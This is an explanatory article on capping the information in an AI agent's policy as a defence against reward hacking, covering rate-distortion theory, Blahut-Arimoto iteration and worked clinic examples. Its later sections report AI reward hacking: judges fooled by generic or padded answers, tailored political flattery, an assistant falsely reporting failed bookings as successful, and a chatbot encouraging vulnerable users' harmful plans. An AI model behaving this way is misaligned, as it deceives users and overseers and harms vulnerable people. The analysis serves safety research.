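# Limiting the Information in an AI Agent's Policy as a Defence Against Reward Hacking

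## What does it mean to cap the information in a policy?

A policy is the rule, possibly a random one, by which an agent picks an action given what it observes. For a language model, the observation is the prompt and the action is the response. Capping the information in a policy means setting a limit, measured in bits, on how much the agent's actions can depend on its observations. Economists and psychologists developed much of the theory to describe people, who cannot take in everything in front of them. An engineer could also impose such a limit on an AI agent, hoping that an agent with less detail to act on would find fewer ways to exploit mistakes in its reward.

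*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) gives the example of a doctor prescribing treatments. Fitting each prescription to the patient's full profile works best but takes effort, so doctors often prescribe treatments that suit most people fairly well. The profile is the observation (S), the prescription is the action (A), and the policy is how the doctor habitually matches prescriptions to profiles.

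Now suppose that the clinic wants healthy patients but pays the doctor according to a satisfaction survey. Health is the true reward, what the scheme's designer wants. The survey score is the proxy reward, the imperfect measure that the doctor works for. The proxy error is the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given patient and prescription. It is usually small, because patients who get better tend to be pleased. But some patients with a cold want antibiotics, which do nothing for a cold, and give high marks to a doctor who prescribes them. A doctor who learns to do this is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in ways that leave true reward unchanged or lower it.

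Overfitting to a reward is different from hacking it. Suppose the doctor has only forty survey forms to learn from, and one patient with a rash gave a high score because he was in a good mood that day. If the doctor now prescribes that patient's ointment for every similar rash, the policy is fitted to a chance result that new forms would not support. More forms would fix the overfitting, but they would not stop the doctor from prescribing the antibiotics, because the survey really does reward those.

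### Counting the bits

Three quantities from information theory are enough to make the cap precise. Entropy measures uncertainty, as the average number of bits it takes to state an outcome:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

An action that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0 bits. One of four equally likely actions has 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions settle which it is. (Some papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; 1 bit is 0.693 nats.)

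Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For a policy it is the uncertainty about the action before anyone looks at the observation, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

This is the policy rate, and a rate cap is an upper limit on it. Suppose the clinic sees four kinds of patient equally often and stocks four drugs, one right for each kind. Five doctors might then behave like this:

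| Policy | H(A) | H(A\|S) | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same drug for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A drug at random, without looking | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |
| The right drug 70% of the time, otherwise one of the other three at random | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 bits |
| One drug for the first two kinds of patient, another for the last two | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| The right drug for each kind | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |

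The prescriptions of the doctor who prescribes at random vary widely but carry no information about the patients. The doctor who is right 70% of the time needs less than a third as much information as one who is always right.

The last quantity, KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)]

The policy rate equals the average KL divergence between what the agent does on each observation and its marginal policy (Gottwald and Braun, 2018, *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*). The marginal policy is the agent's action frequencies averaged over observations. The faultless doctor gives each drug to a quarter of patients overall, but gives each patient the right drug with certainty. The divergence is therefore log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits, for every patient, which matches the table.

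Measuring the policy rate requires comparing the agent's policy with its own marginal policy. This differs from the penalty that developers of language models commonly apply when a model departs from a reference policy, a fixed starting point such as the pretrained model. If the reference is a doctor who prescribes at random, a doctor who gives everyone the same drug is 2 bits away from it but has a policy rate of zero.

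The policy rate also doesn't measure how much an agent learned from its reward. The agent may have needed ten thousand survey forms to discover which single drug scores best across all patients, but its finished policy still has a rate of 0 bits because it prescribes that drug to everyone.

### From messages to decisions

The mathematics of the cap comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. Futrell (2020), in *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production*, illustrates the theory with a sender who lacks the capacity to transmit a picture of a zebra perfectly and must encode it so that what arrives looks approximately right. The rate is the amount of information sent, and the distortion measures how much the received picture differs from the original.

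In *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, Shannon (1959) showed that each tolerable level of average distortion d has a rate R(d), the fewest bits per symbol that will keep distortion to that level. For four equally likely symbols, with every error counting the same, perfect reproduction takes 2 bits per symbol. Tolerating errors 10% of the time reduces this to 1.37 bits, and tolerating them 30% of the time reduces it to 0.64. At 75% it reaches zero, because blind guessing is wrong 75% of the time. The number of bits needed rises much faster over the last few points of accuracy than over earlier ones.

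A coder approaches the limit R(d) by encoding long blocks of symbols together. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, it is safer to read the rate as a measure of how much its actions depend on its observations than as the size of anything it stores.

The same theory can be applied to decisions by treating the policy as the channel, with observations as input and actions as output. The output is judged by how good the action is rather than how closely it resembles the input, so lost reward takes the place of distortion. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as maximising expected reward subject to I(S;A) ≤ R, where R is the cap. They also point out that the fit is imperfect for an agent that acts repeatedly. Compression normally starts with a fixed source and a fixed measure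 of loss. An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, and the value of an action depends on what the policy will do later, so both the source and the measure of loss change as the policy changes.

The cap can also take the form of a price. The agent then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × I(S;A)

where β, the inverse temperature, is the weight on reward against information cost. A larger β makes information cheaper and so means a looser cap. Either way, an alternating procedure called Blahut-Arimoto iteration computes the best policy in small problems.

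The task in an experiment by Liu and colleagues illustrates how reward depends on information. Participants saw one of four images on each trial and pressed one of four keys. The right key for the image was rewarded with probability 0.75 and any other key with probability 0.25. Pressing keys without looking earns an average of 0.375 per trial, while perfect matching, which takes 2 bits, earns 0.75. With 0.64 bits, a player can press the right key 70% of the time and earn 0.60, which is 60% of the possible improvement over pressing keys without looking, with 32% of the information. A large part of the appeal of capping an agent's information is that it can still do much of its job under a tight cap.

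### Where the idea came from

Shannon's 1959 paper hints at the connection with control, though it does not yet offer a theory of decisions. Shannon noticed that compressing a source and sending messages over a noisy channel are in a sense mirror images, and related this to the asymmetry between past and future. People can know the past without controlling it, whereas "we may control the future but have no knowledge of it" (Shannon, quoted in Agarwal and Mitter, 2015, *A randomized covering-packing duality between source and channel coding*).

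According to Futrell, that theory came first from economics. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that people's actions can depend on their observations only through a channel of finite capacity. Sims showed that this limit could play a very similar role to the noisy signals or adjustment costs that standard models used to explain sluggish behaviour. A later survey by Sims, *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, presented the approach as a possible unified explanation for some of the delays and frictions in macroeconomics and finance.

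Researchers in machine learning and robotics then took up the idea. In work from 2011, Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani reversed the problem by looking for the least information an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun used the same foundations to build a general theory of bounded rationality, meaning good decision-making with limited resources. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) consolidates this theory. It describes a limited agent that draws candidates at random from its prior habits instead of comparing all its options. The agent accepts each candidate with probability exp{α(U − U*)}, where U is the candidate's utility, U* is the level the agent aspires to and α corresponds to β above. With α at 5 and U* at 1, the agent accepts an option worth 0.8 about 37% of the time and an option worth 0.2 about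 2% of the time. With α at zero, it takes the first option it draws. In a simulation with a million options, the search effort grew roughly in proportion to α, while the gains in utility shrank. On this account, the bits measure the work of moving from habit to a choice that fits the situation.

Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman applied the framework to experiments on people and called it policy compression. In this theory, when a policy takes more mental effort than people are willing to make, they rely less on the situation and more on what they usually do. Liu and colleagues ran four such experiments, varying the pause between trials, the number of images and the size of the rewards. People adjusted their policy rate from task to task, and a model in which effort rises with the square of the rate described their behaviour better than one in which it rises in proportion to the rate.

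### The proposal for AI safety

The work on people takes the limit as a fact about the agent and describes how to live with it, whereas the safety proposal imposes the limit on purpose. The proposal starts from the observation that a proxy reward worth using must broadly agree with the true reward. The survey, for example, does generally favour doctors who cure people. The proxy's errors occur in particular situations, and to exploit one, an agent has to recognise the situation and choose the action that scores well there. Patients seeking antibiotics may look like any other patient with a cold, apart from a few hints in how they describe their symptoms, and picking up those hints takes information.

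A doctor whose policy can hold only a few bits of information will use them for the distinctions that raise survey scores most. Telling pneumonia from a cold comes first, because patients are very unhappy when the doctor confuses the two. Telling cold patients who want antibiotics from other cold patients comes much later, if there are bits left for it. As the cap tightens, the exploits should therefore disappear before good medical care does, leaving the broad behaviour that the clinic intended. This appeals to designers because nobody has to know in advance where the errors in the reward are.

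*Robust Predictable Control* (2021) makes a closely related claim about robustness rather than flawed rewards: an agent limited to few bits "will avoid risky behaviors that require more bits to execute". The paper adds that if an agent ignores 99.9% of the bits it receives, corrupting one at random is unlikely to change what it does. Futrell also cites a 2012 result by Rubin, Shamir and Tishby that policies trained with a mutual-information penalty are simpler and less prone to overfit their environment.

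The capped agent still optimises the proxy reward, the only reward it has. The mathematics gives the most proxy reward for a given number of bits, and true reward does not appear in it. The proposal therefore assumes that exploiting a flawed reward takes more information about the observations than doing what the designer wanted. This assumption needs testing, and it can fail, since a doctor could prescribe antibiotics to every patient without knowing anything about them. It also remains to be tested whether any protection found for an agent with four observations and four actions survives in a large language model, which can meet practically any prompt and give practically any response.

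## How is the best policy under a cap computed?

When an agent has few possible observations and actions, a simple loop finds its best capped policy, often within a few dozen rounds. Each round takes the agent's overall action frequencies as given and calculates how far the agent should depart from them for each observation. It then recomputes those frequencies from the resulting policy.

### The objective and the form of its solution

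Write p(s) for how often observation s occurs, π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a on seeing s, and r(s,a) for the proxy reward that follows. The marginal policy is then p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s), summing over observations. With C as the cap, the problem is to

maximise Σ p(s) π(a|s) r(s,a), subject to I(S;A) ≤ C

or, in the penalised form, to maximise average reward − (1/β) × I(S;A). The formulas in this section use natural logarithms, so they count information in nats, but the results below are in bits.

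The parameter β links the two forms. At the penalised agent's optimal policy, one more nat of policy rate would increase its reward by about 1/β. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives the same relation for compression, where the multiplier is the slope of the curve relating rate to distortion. Solving the penalised problem for many values of β therefore gives the best reward available at each rate, apart from a gap that appears in the example below.

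The awkward part of the problem is the marginal. If the doctor changes what one kind of patient gets, the overall frequencies of the drugs change too, and with them the information cost of every other prescription. Gottwald and Braun get round this by replacing the marginal with a reference distribution q(a) that can be chosen freely, and then maximising over the policy and the reference together:

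F(π, q) = Σ p(s) π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − (1/β) log( π(a|s) / q(a) ) ]

This leaves the answer unchanged because the policy's average KL divergence from any such q equals I(S;A) plus the KL divergence of the policy's marginal from q. The second term is never negative, and it is zero when q is the marginal. So the best reference for any policy is its own marginal, and with that reference the penalty equals the policy rate.

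With q held fixed, each observation becomes a separate problem. The only constraint is that the action probabilities sum to one, which a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

r(s,a) − (1/β) [ log( π(a|s) / q(a) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Solving for π(a|s), and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

π(a|s) = q(a) exp(β r(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ q(a) exp(β r(s,a)), summing over actions

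At the optimum, q is the marginal, so each action's probability is its marginal probability times exp(β × reward), normalised. The policy starts from how often the agent takes each action overall, then shifts probability towards the actions that earn more reward on the current observation. If two actions have the same marginal probability and one earns 0.2 more reward, the odds in its favour are 1.8 to 1 at β = 3 and 7.4 to 1 at β = 10. Only differences in reward between actions matter, because a bonus added to every action on some observation multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which cancels in the normalisation.

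Economists know this formula as a variant of the multinomial logit, a standard model of how people choose among discrete options. Matějka and McKay derived it in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* for a decision-maker who loses some utility by acquiring information. The choice probabilities depend on the options' true payoffs and on prior beliefs, which enter the formula above through the marginal. For example, a doctor who expects mostly colds will lean towards cold remedies even before the patient speaks.

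### The Blahut-Arimoto updates

The formula isn't yet an answer, because the marginal on its right-hand side depends on the policy on its left. Blahut-Arimoto iteration deals with this by starting from a guess, usually that all actions are equally common, and repeating two updates:

1. Policy update: π(a|s) ← p(a) exp(β r(s,a)) / Z(s), for every observation.
2. Marginal update: p(a) ← Σ p(s) π(a|s), for every action.

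Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently developed the method in 1972. In *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, Blahut (1972) wrote the rate-distortion function as a double minimum, which is the compression counterpart of maximising F over both π and q.

The loop converges because neither update can lower F. The policy update picks the best π for the current q, and the marginal update picks the best q for the current π. F also can't exceed the largest available reward, so it must level off. Because F is jointly concave in π and q, it has no local maximum below the global one where the loop could get stuck. Csiszar (1974) proved that with a finite set of outputs (here, actions) the sequence converges to a point on the optimal curve.

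*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) bounds how fast the loop converges. From a uniform start with n actions, the average shortfall in F over the first M rounds is at most log(n)/(βM), so doubling the number of rounds halves the bound. Convergence is often much faster. For a biased coin, Krishnamachari's runs typically reached the limit of machine precision in 20 to 50 rounds and matched the known formula. *A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms* (2023) explains some of this extra speed by showing that the loop is a special case of mirror descent, a general optimisation method. Under stronger conditions on the problem, mirror descent closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each round.

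The policy update multiplies probabilities, so an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward, and the convergence guarantee holds only if every action starts with a nonzero probability. The loop also works with a fixed set of actions. *The information bottleneck method* describes an equivalent limit in compression, where the algorithm finds the best way to assign inputs to a given set of representatives but doesn't improve the representatives themselves.

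### Five drugs, worked by hand

The earlier clinic example has four equally common kinds of patient and four drugs, each right for one kind. A matched drug earns a survey score of 1 from its own kind of patient and 0 from the others. The example now also includes a fifth drug, a general remedy that earns 0.8 from everybody. All these scores are proxy reward, the only reward the computation uses.

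Suppose β = 3 and each drug starts at 0.20. For any patient, the right drug gets a weight of 0.20 × exp(3), or 4.02. The general remedy gets 0.20 × exp(2.4), or 2.20, and each of the three wrong drugs stays at 0.20. The weights add up to 6.82. Dividing each weight by this total gives the probability that the doctor prescribes that drug, which is 0.59 for the right drug, 0.32 for the general remedy and 0.03 for each wrong drug.

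The marginal update then averages over patients. The general remedy had the same probability for everyone, so it stays at 0.32. Each matched drug was likely for one kind of patient and unlikely for three, and its share falls to 0.17. In the next round the general remedy therefore starts from a stronger position:

| After round | Marginal probability of the general remedy | Proxy reward | Policy rate (bits) | Reward minus information cost |
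|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.847 | 0.84 | 0.654 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.837 | 0.65 | 0.687 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.826 | 0.45 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.810 | 0.17 | 0.771 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.01 | 0.799 |

The proxy reward falls from round to round while the penalised objective rises, because at this penalty weight the small gain from matching drugs to patients is less than the penalty for the information it requires. The speed bound is nearly exact here, allowing an average shortfall of 0.054 over ten rounds when the actual average is 0.053.

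By the end the doctor has in effect stopped considering four of the five drugs. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that this is a general feature of the model, in which a decision-maker penalised for using information may consider only some of the options. An ordinary logit rule, which has no marginal, would always give every drug a nonzero probability.

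### Where the solution flips

The symmetry of the example makes it possible to follow the loop exactly. Each round multiplies the odds of the general remedy against the matched drugs by the same factor:

k = 4 exp(0.8β) / (exp(β) + 3)

At β = 3, k is 1.91, so the best policy gives everyone the general remedy. At β = 8, k is 0.81, so the best policy never uses it. The policy switches abruptly at k = 1, where exp(β) + 3 = 4 exp(0.8β), which gives a β of about 6.92. Just below that value, the best policy ignores the patient and always gives the general remedy, using 0 bits and scoring 0.8. Just above it, the best policy uses only the matched drugs and picks the right one 99.7% of the time, using about 1.97 bits and scoring 0.997.

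The loop slows down near the flip, because k is close to 1 and each round changes little. Getting the general remedy to 99% takes ten rounds at β = 3 but about 260 at β = 6.8. Agmon, Benger and colleagues studied this kind of slowdown in *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems* (2021). In a compression problem with four possible outputs, where new outputs come into use at three critical values of β, they found that the number of rounds rose roughly tenfold near each critical value. Their proof assumes that the solution changes continuously with β, so it doesn't cover a jump like the clinic's, although the loop slows down in both cases.

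Agmon and colleagues also explain what happens to an agent that starts without some of its options. Suppose the doctor has only ever prescribed the general remedy and β is 8. The loop leaves that policy unchanged, even though it is no longer the best one. But the policy is unstable, because if the matched drugs are given even a tiny probability, their odds grow by about 24% a round until they take over. Agmon and colleagues found it faster to solve for a large β first and then lower β in steps, starting each run from the previous solution. A programmer who does this should check that no action's probability has been rounded down to zero along the way, since the loop could never restore that action.

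### Solving for a hard cap

Suppose the designer wants a cap of exactly 1 bit. Every β below 6.92 gives 0 bits and every β above it gives at least 1.97, so only the threshold could give 1 bit. At the threshold, k is exactly 1, so the loop leaves the odds unchanged, and many mixtures tie for best.

One member of that family uses 1 bit. Before looking at the patient, the doctor in effect tosses a slightly biased coin, giving the general remedy with probability 0.49 and otherwise applying the near-perfect matching policy. The coin carries no information about the patient, so the policy rate is 0.51 × 1.97 bits, or 1 bit, and the average score is 0.90. With 1 bit but no general remedy, the doctor could score only about 0.81. For any cap between 0 and 1.97 bits, the best policy is a mixture of this kind, and each additional bit raises the score by 0.10.

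A penalty and a hard cap are interchangeable for most purposes, but on a problem like this one, tuning the penalty weight produces only agents that ignore their observations or use nearly all of them. Designers who care about the number of bits should therefore solve for the cap directly.

*Variations on a Theme by Blahut and Arimoto* (2023), published in journal form as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions*, shows how to compute the best policy under a given cap by updating the multiplier in every round instead of fixing it in advance. For a rate cap, each round uses a one-dimensional search to find the β at which the new policy's average KL divergence from the current marginal equals the cap, then updates the marginal as usual. In the clinic example, with a cap of 1 bit and a uniform start, β is about 3.3, 4.2, 5.9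 and 6.8 in the first four rounds and settles at 6.92, with the general remedy at 49%. The error is still guaranteed to shrink at least in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

### Tasks with many steps

So far each patient has been a separate problem. In most reinforcement learning, the agent acts repeatedly and has to weigh later rewards as well as the immediate one. The usual tool is a value function V(s), which gives the total reward the agent can expect from situation s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1.

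Leibfried and Grau-Moya extend the policy update to account for future steps by replacing the reward r(s,a) in the exponent with r(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next situation), where V is net of future information costs. An inner loop runs the Blahut-Arimoto updates for the current values, and an outer loop recomputes the values from the resulting policy.

The outer loop is harder to analyse than ordinary reinforcement learning, where an algorithm can update each situation's value separately. Here the marginal averages the agent's behaviour across all situations, so changing the policy in one situation affects the amount of information measured in the others. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that the inner loop converges for given values and a fixed distribution over situations. They and earlier researchers have only evidence from small grid worlds that the two loops converge together.

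The policy also changes which situations occur. A doctor who treats pneumonia early will see fewer patients with advanced pneumonia, which changes p(s), then the marginal, and then the amount of information needed to treat everybody else. The agent can also use less information by steering towards situations in which its usual action works, which the one-patient doctor could not do. Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani avoided this complication by computing the marginal from a fixed distribution over situations. Leibfried and Grau-Moya point out that this makes little sense for a simulated robot, since many combinations of joint positions never arise. They instead average over a stored record of situations the robot has visited.

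Practical algorithms usually drop the inner loop and charge for information as they go. At each step the agent receives

r(s,a) − (1/β) [ log π(a|s) − log p(a) ]

in place of the plain reward. Suppose the agent is certain to take some action in this situation and takes it half the time overall. At β = 3 the charge is 0.23. If it takes the action only 1% of the time overall, the charge is 1.54. The charge can also be negative. An agent that takes an action with probability 0.1 here and 0.4 overall gets 0.46 added to its reward when it does so. Averaged over actions and situations, and with an accurate marginal, the charge equals the policy rate divided by β, which is never negative.

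The agent also needs an estimate of its own marginal. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, use a running average in an algorithm called MI-SARSA. It starts with all actions equally common. After each step it shrinks every action's estimated frequency by a small fraction λ and adds λ to the action just taken, so with λ at 0.01 the estimate reflects roughly the last hundred actions. It then subtracts the information charge from the reward and updates its estimate of how good that action is in that situation. (Wu and Sims use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here.)

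Robots choose from a continuous range of movements, so their marginal can't be estimated by counting actions. *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* (Malloy, Sims and colleagues, 2020) treats the marginal as a bell curve and keeps a running estimate of its mean and variance, while Leibfried and Grau-Moya train a separate neural network to imitate the stored actions. (The Sims on the 2020 and 2026 papers is the cognitive scientist Chris R. Sims, not the economist behind rational inattention.) All of these estimates lag behind the policy because they use actions from earlier in training. Leibfried and Grau-Moya warn that the penalty can therefore keep an agent near its past actions when better ones are available.

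MI-SARSA differs from the exact solution in another way too. Its agent picks actions by an ordinary logit rule with a temperature τ, not by multiplying the marginal by exp(β × reward). In a one-step task, and with w as the penalty weight, the estimates settle where π(a|s) is proportional to

p(a)^(w/(w+τ)) × exp( r(s,a)/(w+τ) )

As the temperature τ approaches zero, this becomes the capped solution. At higher temperatures, the marginal has less influence and the agent behaves more randomly than the cap requires. The algorithm then penalises both policy rate, with weight w, and predictability, with weight τ.

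### Entropy bonuses and fixed references

A penalty on predictability is the same thing as an entropy bonus, which many reinforcement learning algorithms include to keep the agent exploring. It is easy to confuse with a cap on policy rate because both make actions more random. Malloy and colleagues show how the methods are related by writing them with one formula, in which the agent's reward at each step is

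r(s,a) − (1/β) log [ π(a|s) / ρ(a|s) ]

and only the reference ρ differs. A uniform ρ gives the entropy bonus, and a chosen default policy gives what researchers call KL-regularised reinforcement learning. When ρ is the agent's own marginal, the formula gives the penalty on policy rate. The first two references stay put while the agent optimises against them, although some methods train the default policy alongside the agent. The marginal always moves with the policy.

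The clinic shows how much the reference matters. The fixed reference in this table is a doctor who gives the general remedy to half of all patients and each matched drug to one patient in eight, without looking:

| Reference | General remedy at β = 3 | Proxy reward at β = 3 | Policy rate at β = 3 | Proxy reward as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (entropy bonus) | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.84 bits | 0.36 |
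| Fixed doctor | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 bits | 0.53 |
| Own marginal (rate penalty) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 bits | 0.80 |

Blahut-Arimoto iteration from a uniform start produces the entropy-bonus policy in its first round, before the marginal has changed. This policy scores highest in the middle column, but the best policy with the same 0.84 bits of information would score 0.88. The last column shows what each doctor does when the penalty for departing from the reference is very large. The doctor with the entropy bonus prescribes at random, the one with the fixed reference copies the reference doctor, and the one with the rate penalty prescribes the best single drug. Leibfried and Grau-Moya found the same contrast in a grid world. With a small β, a fixed uniform reference gave values that reflected random behaviour, whereas an optimised reference gave the values of the best policy that ignores the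 situation.

By the identity used in the derivation, if the reference ignores the observation, the average KL penalty equals the policy rate plus the divergence of the agent's marginal distribution over actions from the reference. With a uniform reference, the second term penalises the agent for choosing some actions more often than others. For the doctor who always gives the general remedy, this term is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, which is a penalty of 0.54 in reward at β = 3.

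The penalty implied by an entropy bonus grows with the number of available drugs. Suppose the clinic adds 95 drugs that score zero with every patient. At β = 3, a doctor with an entropy bonus would prescribe a useless or wrong drug 76% of the time, because there are so many of them and each keeps some probability. A doctor with a rate penalty would still give everyone the general remedy, because the useless drugs have zero probability in the marginal.

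The same identity shows that the policy rate can't exceed the average KL divergence from a reference that ignores the observation, so a KL penalty that limits this divergence also caps the rate. This bound can fail if the reference responds to observations. For example, if the reference is a doctor who already gives every patient the matched drug, an agent that copies the doctor exactly incurs no penalty, yet its policy rate is the full 2 bits. A pretrained language model also responds to its observations, because its output depends heavily on the prompt. Keeping a trained model close to it limits how far training changes the model's behaviour, but not how much that behaviour depends on what the model reads.

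The penalty's effect also depends on whether its weight changes during training. Malloy and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Jordi Grau-Moya and others, that penalises mutual information to improve exploration and then reduces the weight as training goes on. The agent learns under a rate penalty, but its finished policy has no cap. Malloy and colleagues keep the weight in place so that the penalty shapes the final policy.

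## Does the cap stop an agent from exploiting errors in its reward?

A rate cap removes exploits that require more information about the observations than honest behaviour does. When an exploit requires less information than honest behaviour, a tight cap pushes the agent towards it. The calculation behind the cap uses only proxy reward and policy rate, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The example of the clinic with five drugs can illustrate either case with the same survey scores.

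### Two readings of the same scores

In that example, each of the four drugs scores 1 for the kind of patient it matches and 0 for the rest, while the general remedy scores 0.8 for every patient.

Suppose first that the matched drugs are the exploits. Each kind of patient wants a particular pill that does them no good, and gives full marks to a doctor who works out which one. The general remedy does treat people, and its true reward is 0.8, the same as its score. Now suppose that the matched drugs are real cures, whose true reward equals their score, and that the general remedy is a mild sedative. It leaves every patient content but no healthier, so its true reward is 0.

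| Cap | What the doctor does | Proxy reward | True reward if the matched drugs are the exploits | True reward if the general remedy is the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | General remedy for everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 bit | General remedy 49% of the time, otherwise almost always the matched drug | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| None | The matched drug every time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The doctor behaves identically in the last two columns because Blahut-Arimoto iteration uses the same inputs under both readings. The designer therefore sees the survey score rise from 0.80 to 1.00 in both cases as the cap loosens. But the designer should keep the cap at 0 bits under the first reading and remove it under the second. A compromise cap of 1 bit loses about half of the available true reward under either reading.

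A penalty for departing from a fixed reference has the same weakness. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, points out that if the reference gives two outputs equal probability, the one with the higher proxy reward becomes more likely even when it is worse. The same is true of a capped policy on each observation, where the reference is the agent's own marginal.

### Hacks that need no detail

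Many real exploits resemble the sedative. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. An agent can exploit it by adding the same padding to every answer, which doesn't raise its policy rate. Wahi also reports that, in a production system, an automatic revision to a prompt adopted vocabulary that an AI judge scored highly. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

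The extreme case is an agent that ignores its input, so its policy rate is exactly 0 bits. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested such an agent, a "null model" that gives the same response to every instruction. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, even though its response was unrelated to the instructions.

Ordinary training can produce a policy much like the null model, which was designed to cheat. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a model was trained to solve problems while another language model judged its answers. The model collapsed into writing short, generic openings with no solution after them, and the judge kept accepting these whatever the question was. Response length fell below 30 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) while the KL divergence from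 the starting model surged, so a penalty on that divergence would at least register the change. A policy-rate penalty would favour the change, because the model can write a stock opening without reading the problem it is supposed to solve.

A habit can also stop depending on the input as training goes on. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal that favoured words for such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the signal came from training a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. At that stage the habit depended largely on one feature of the input, the choice of personality. A feedback loop in training then spread it to other modes, where it appeared without that personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before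 finding the cause, and the model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

An assistant can flatter users without any information about them by telling everyone they are right. Arguing for each user's own side of a political question requires some information, which is 1 bit if users divide evenly between two sides and the assistant has one stock reply for each. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this tailored flattery when they trained language models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The models inferred users' political opinions from their questions and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

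Another of their tasks shows why honesty can require more information than lying. The assistant tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the simulated user couldn't see. After training, the assistant often lied that the booking had gone through. In practice some bookings succeed and some fail, so an honest assistant has to read the tool's output to report the result, while one that always announces success can ignore it. A tight enough cap would therefore allow the policy of always announcing success but rule out the honest one.

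### Hacks that need some

The clearest case for a cap comes from the same work by Williams and colleagues. In one set of conversations, users asked a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as returning to drugs. Some vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged those users and behaved appropriately with the others.

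A chatbot that couldn't pick up the hints would have to treat everyone alike. Since 98% of users reward sensible advice, its best policy would probably be to give sensible advice to all of them. The safety proposal relies on this mechanism, which would work here because vulnerable users are rare. In a version of the experiment where every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them all. A cap would not have prevented this, because the model didn't need to tell users apart. So the amount of information an exploit requires can depend on the mix of users.

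### What the cap does guarantee

A limit on policy rate does give one guarantee about proxy error, and it needs no assumption about which actions are exploits. It compares the agent with its own marginal policy, the version of itself that takes the same actions equally often but without looking. Write e(s,a) for the proxy error of action a on observation s. The two average errors are

- for the policy: Σ p(s) π(a|s) e(s,a)
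- for its marginal policy: Σ p(s) p(a) e(s,a)

Both sums weight the same errors. They differ only in the joint probabilities of observations and actions, which are p(s)π(a|s) in the first and p(s)p(a) in the second. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. If every error lies within an interval of width M, the two averages can differ by at most M times this distance. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance in turn to the square root of half the KL divergence, in nats. For these two distributions the KL divergence is the policy rate itself, so

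average error of the policy − average error of its marginal policy ≤ M × √(I(S;A)/2)

The result is a special case of a lemma in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017), which studies overfitting but proves the lemma for any two dependent variables. Wahi gives a version for a fixed reference policy, which replaces the policy rate with the average KL divergence from the reference, and calls it elementary. Earlier, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) used Pinsker's inequality in the same way to limit how far a bounded reward can rise. Mroueh regards boundedness as unrealistic, because most reward models can in principle give any score, and extends the result to rewards whose extreme values are about as rare as a bell curve's. The next section covers errors with heavier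 tails.

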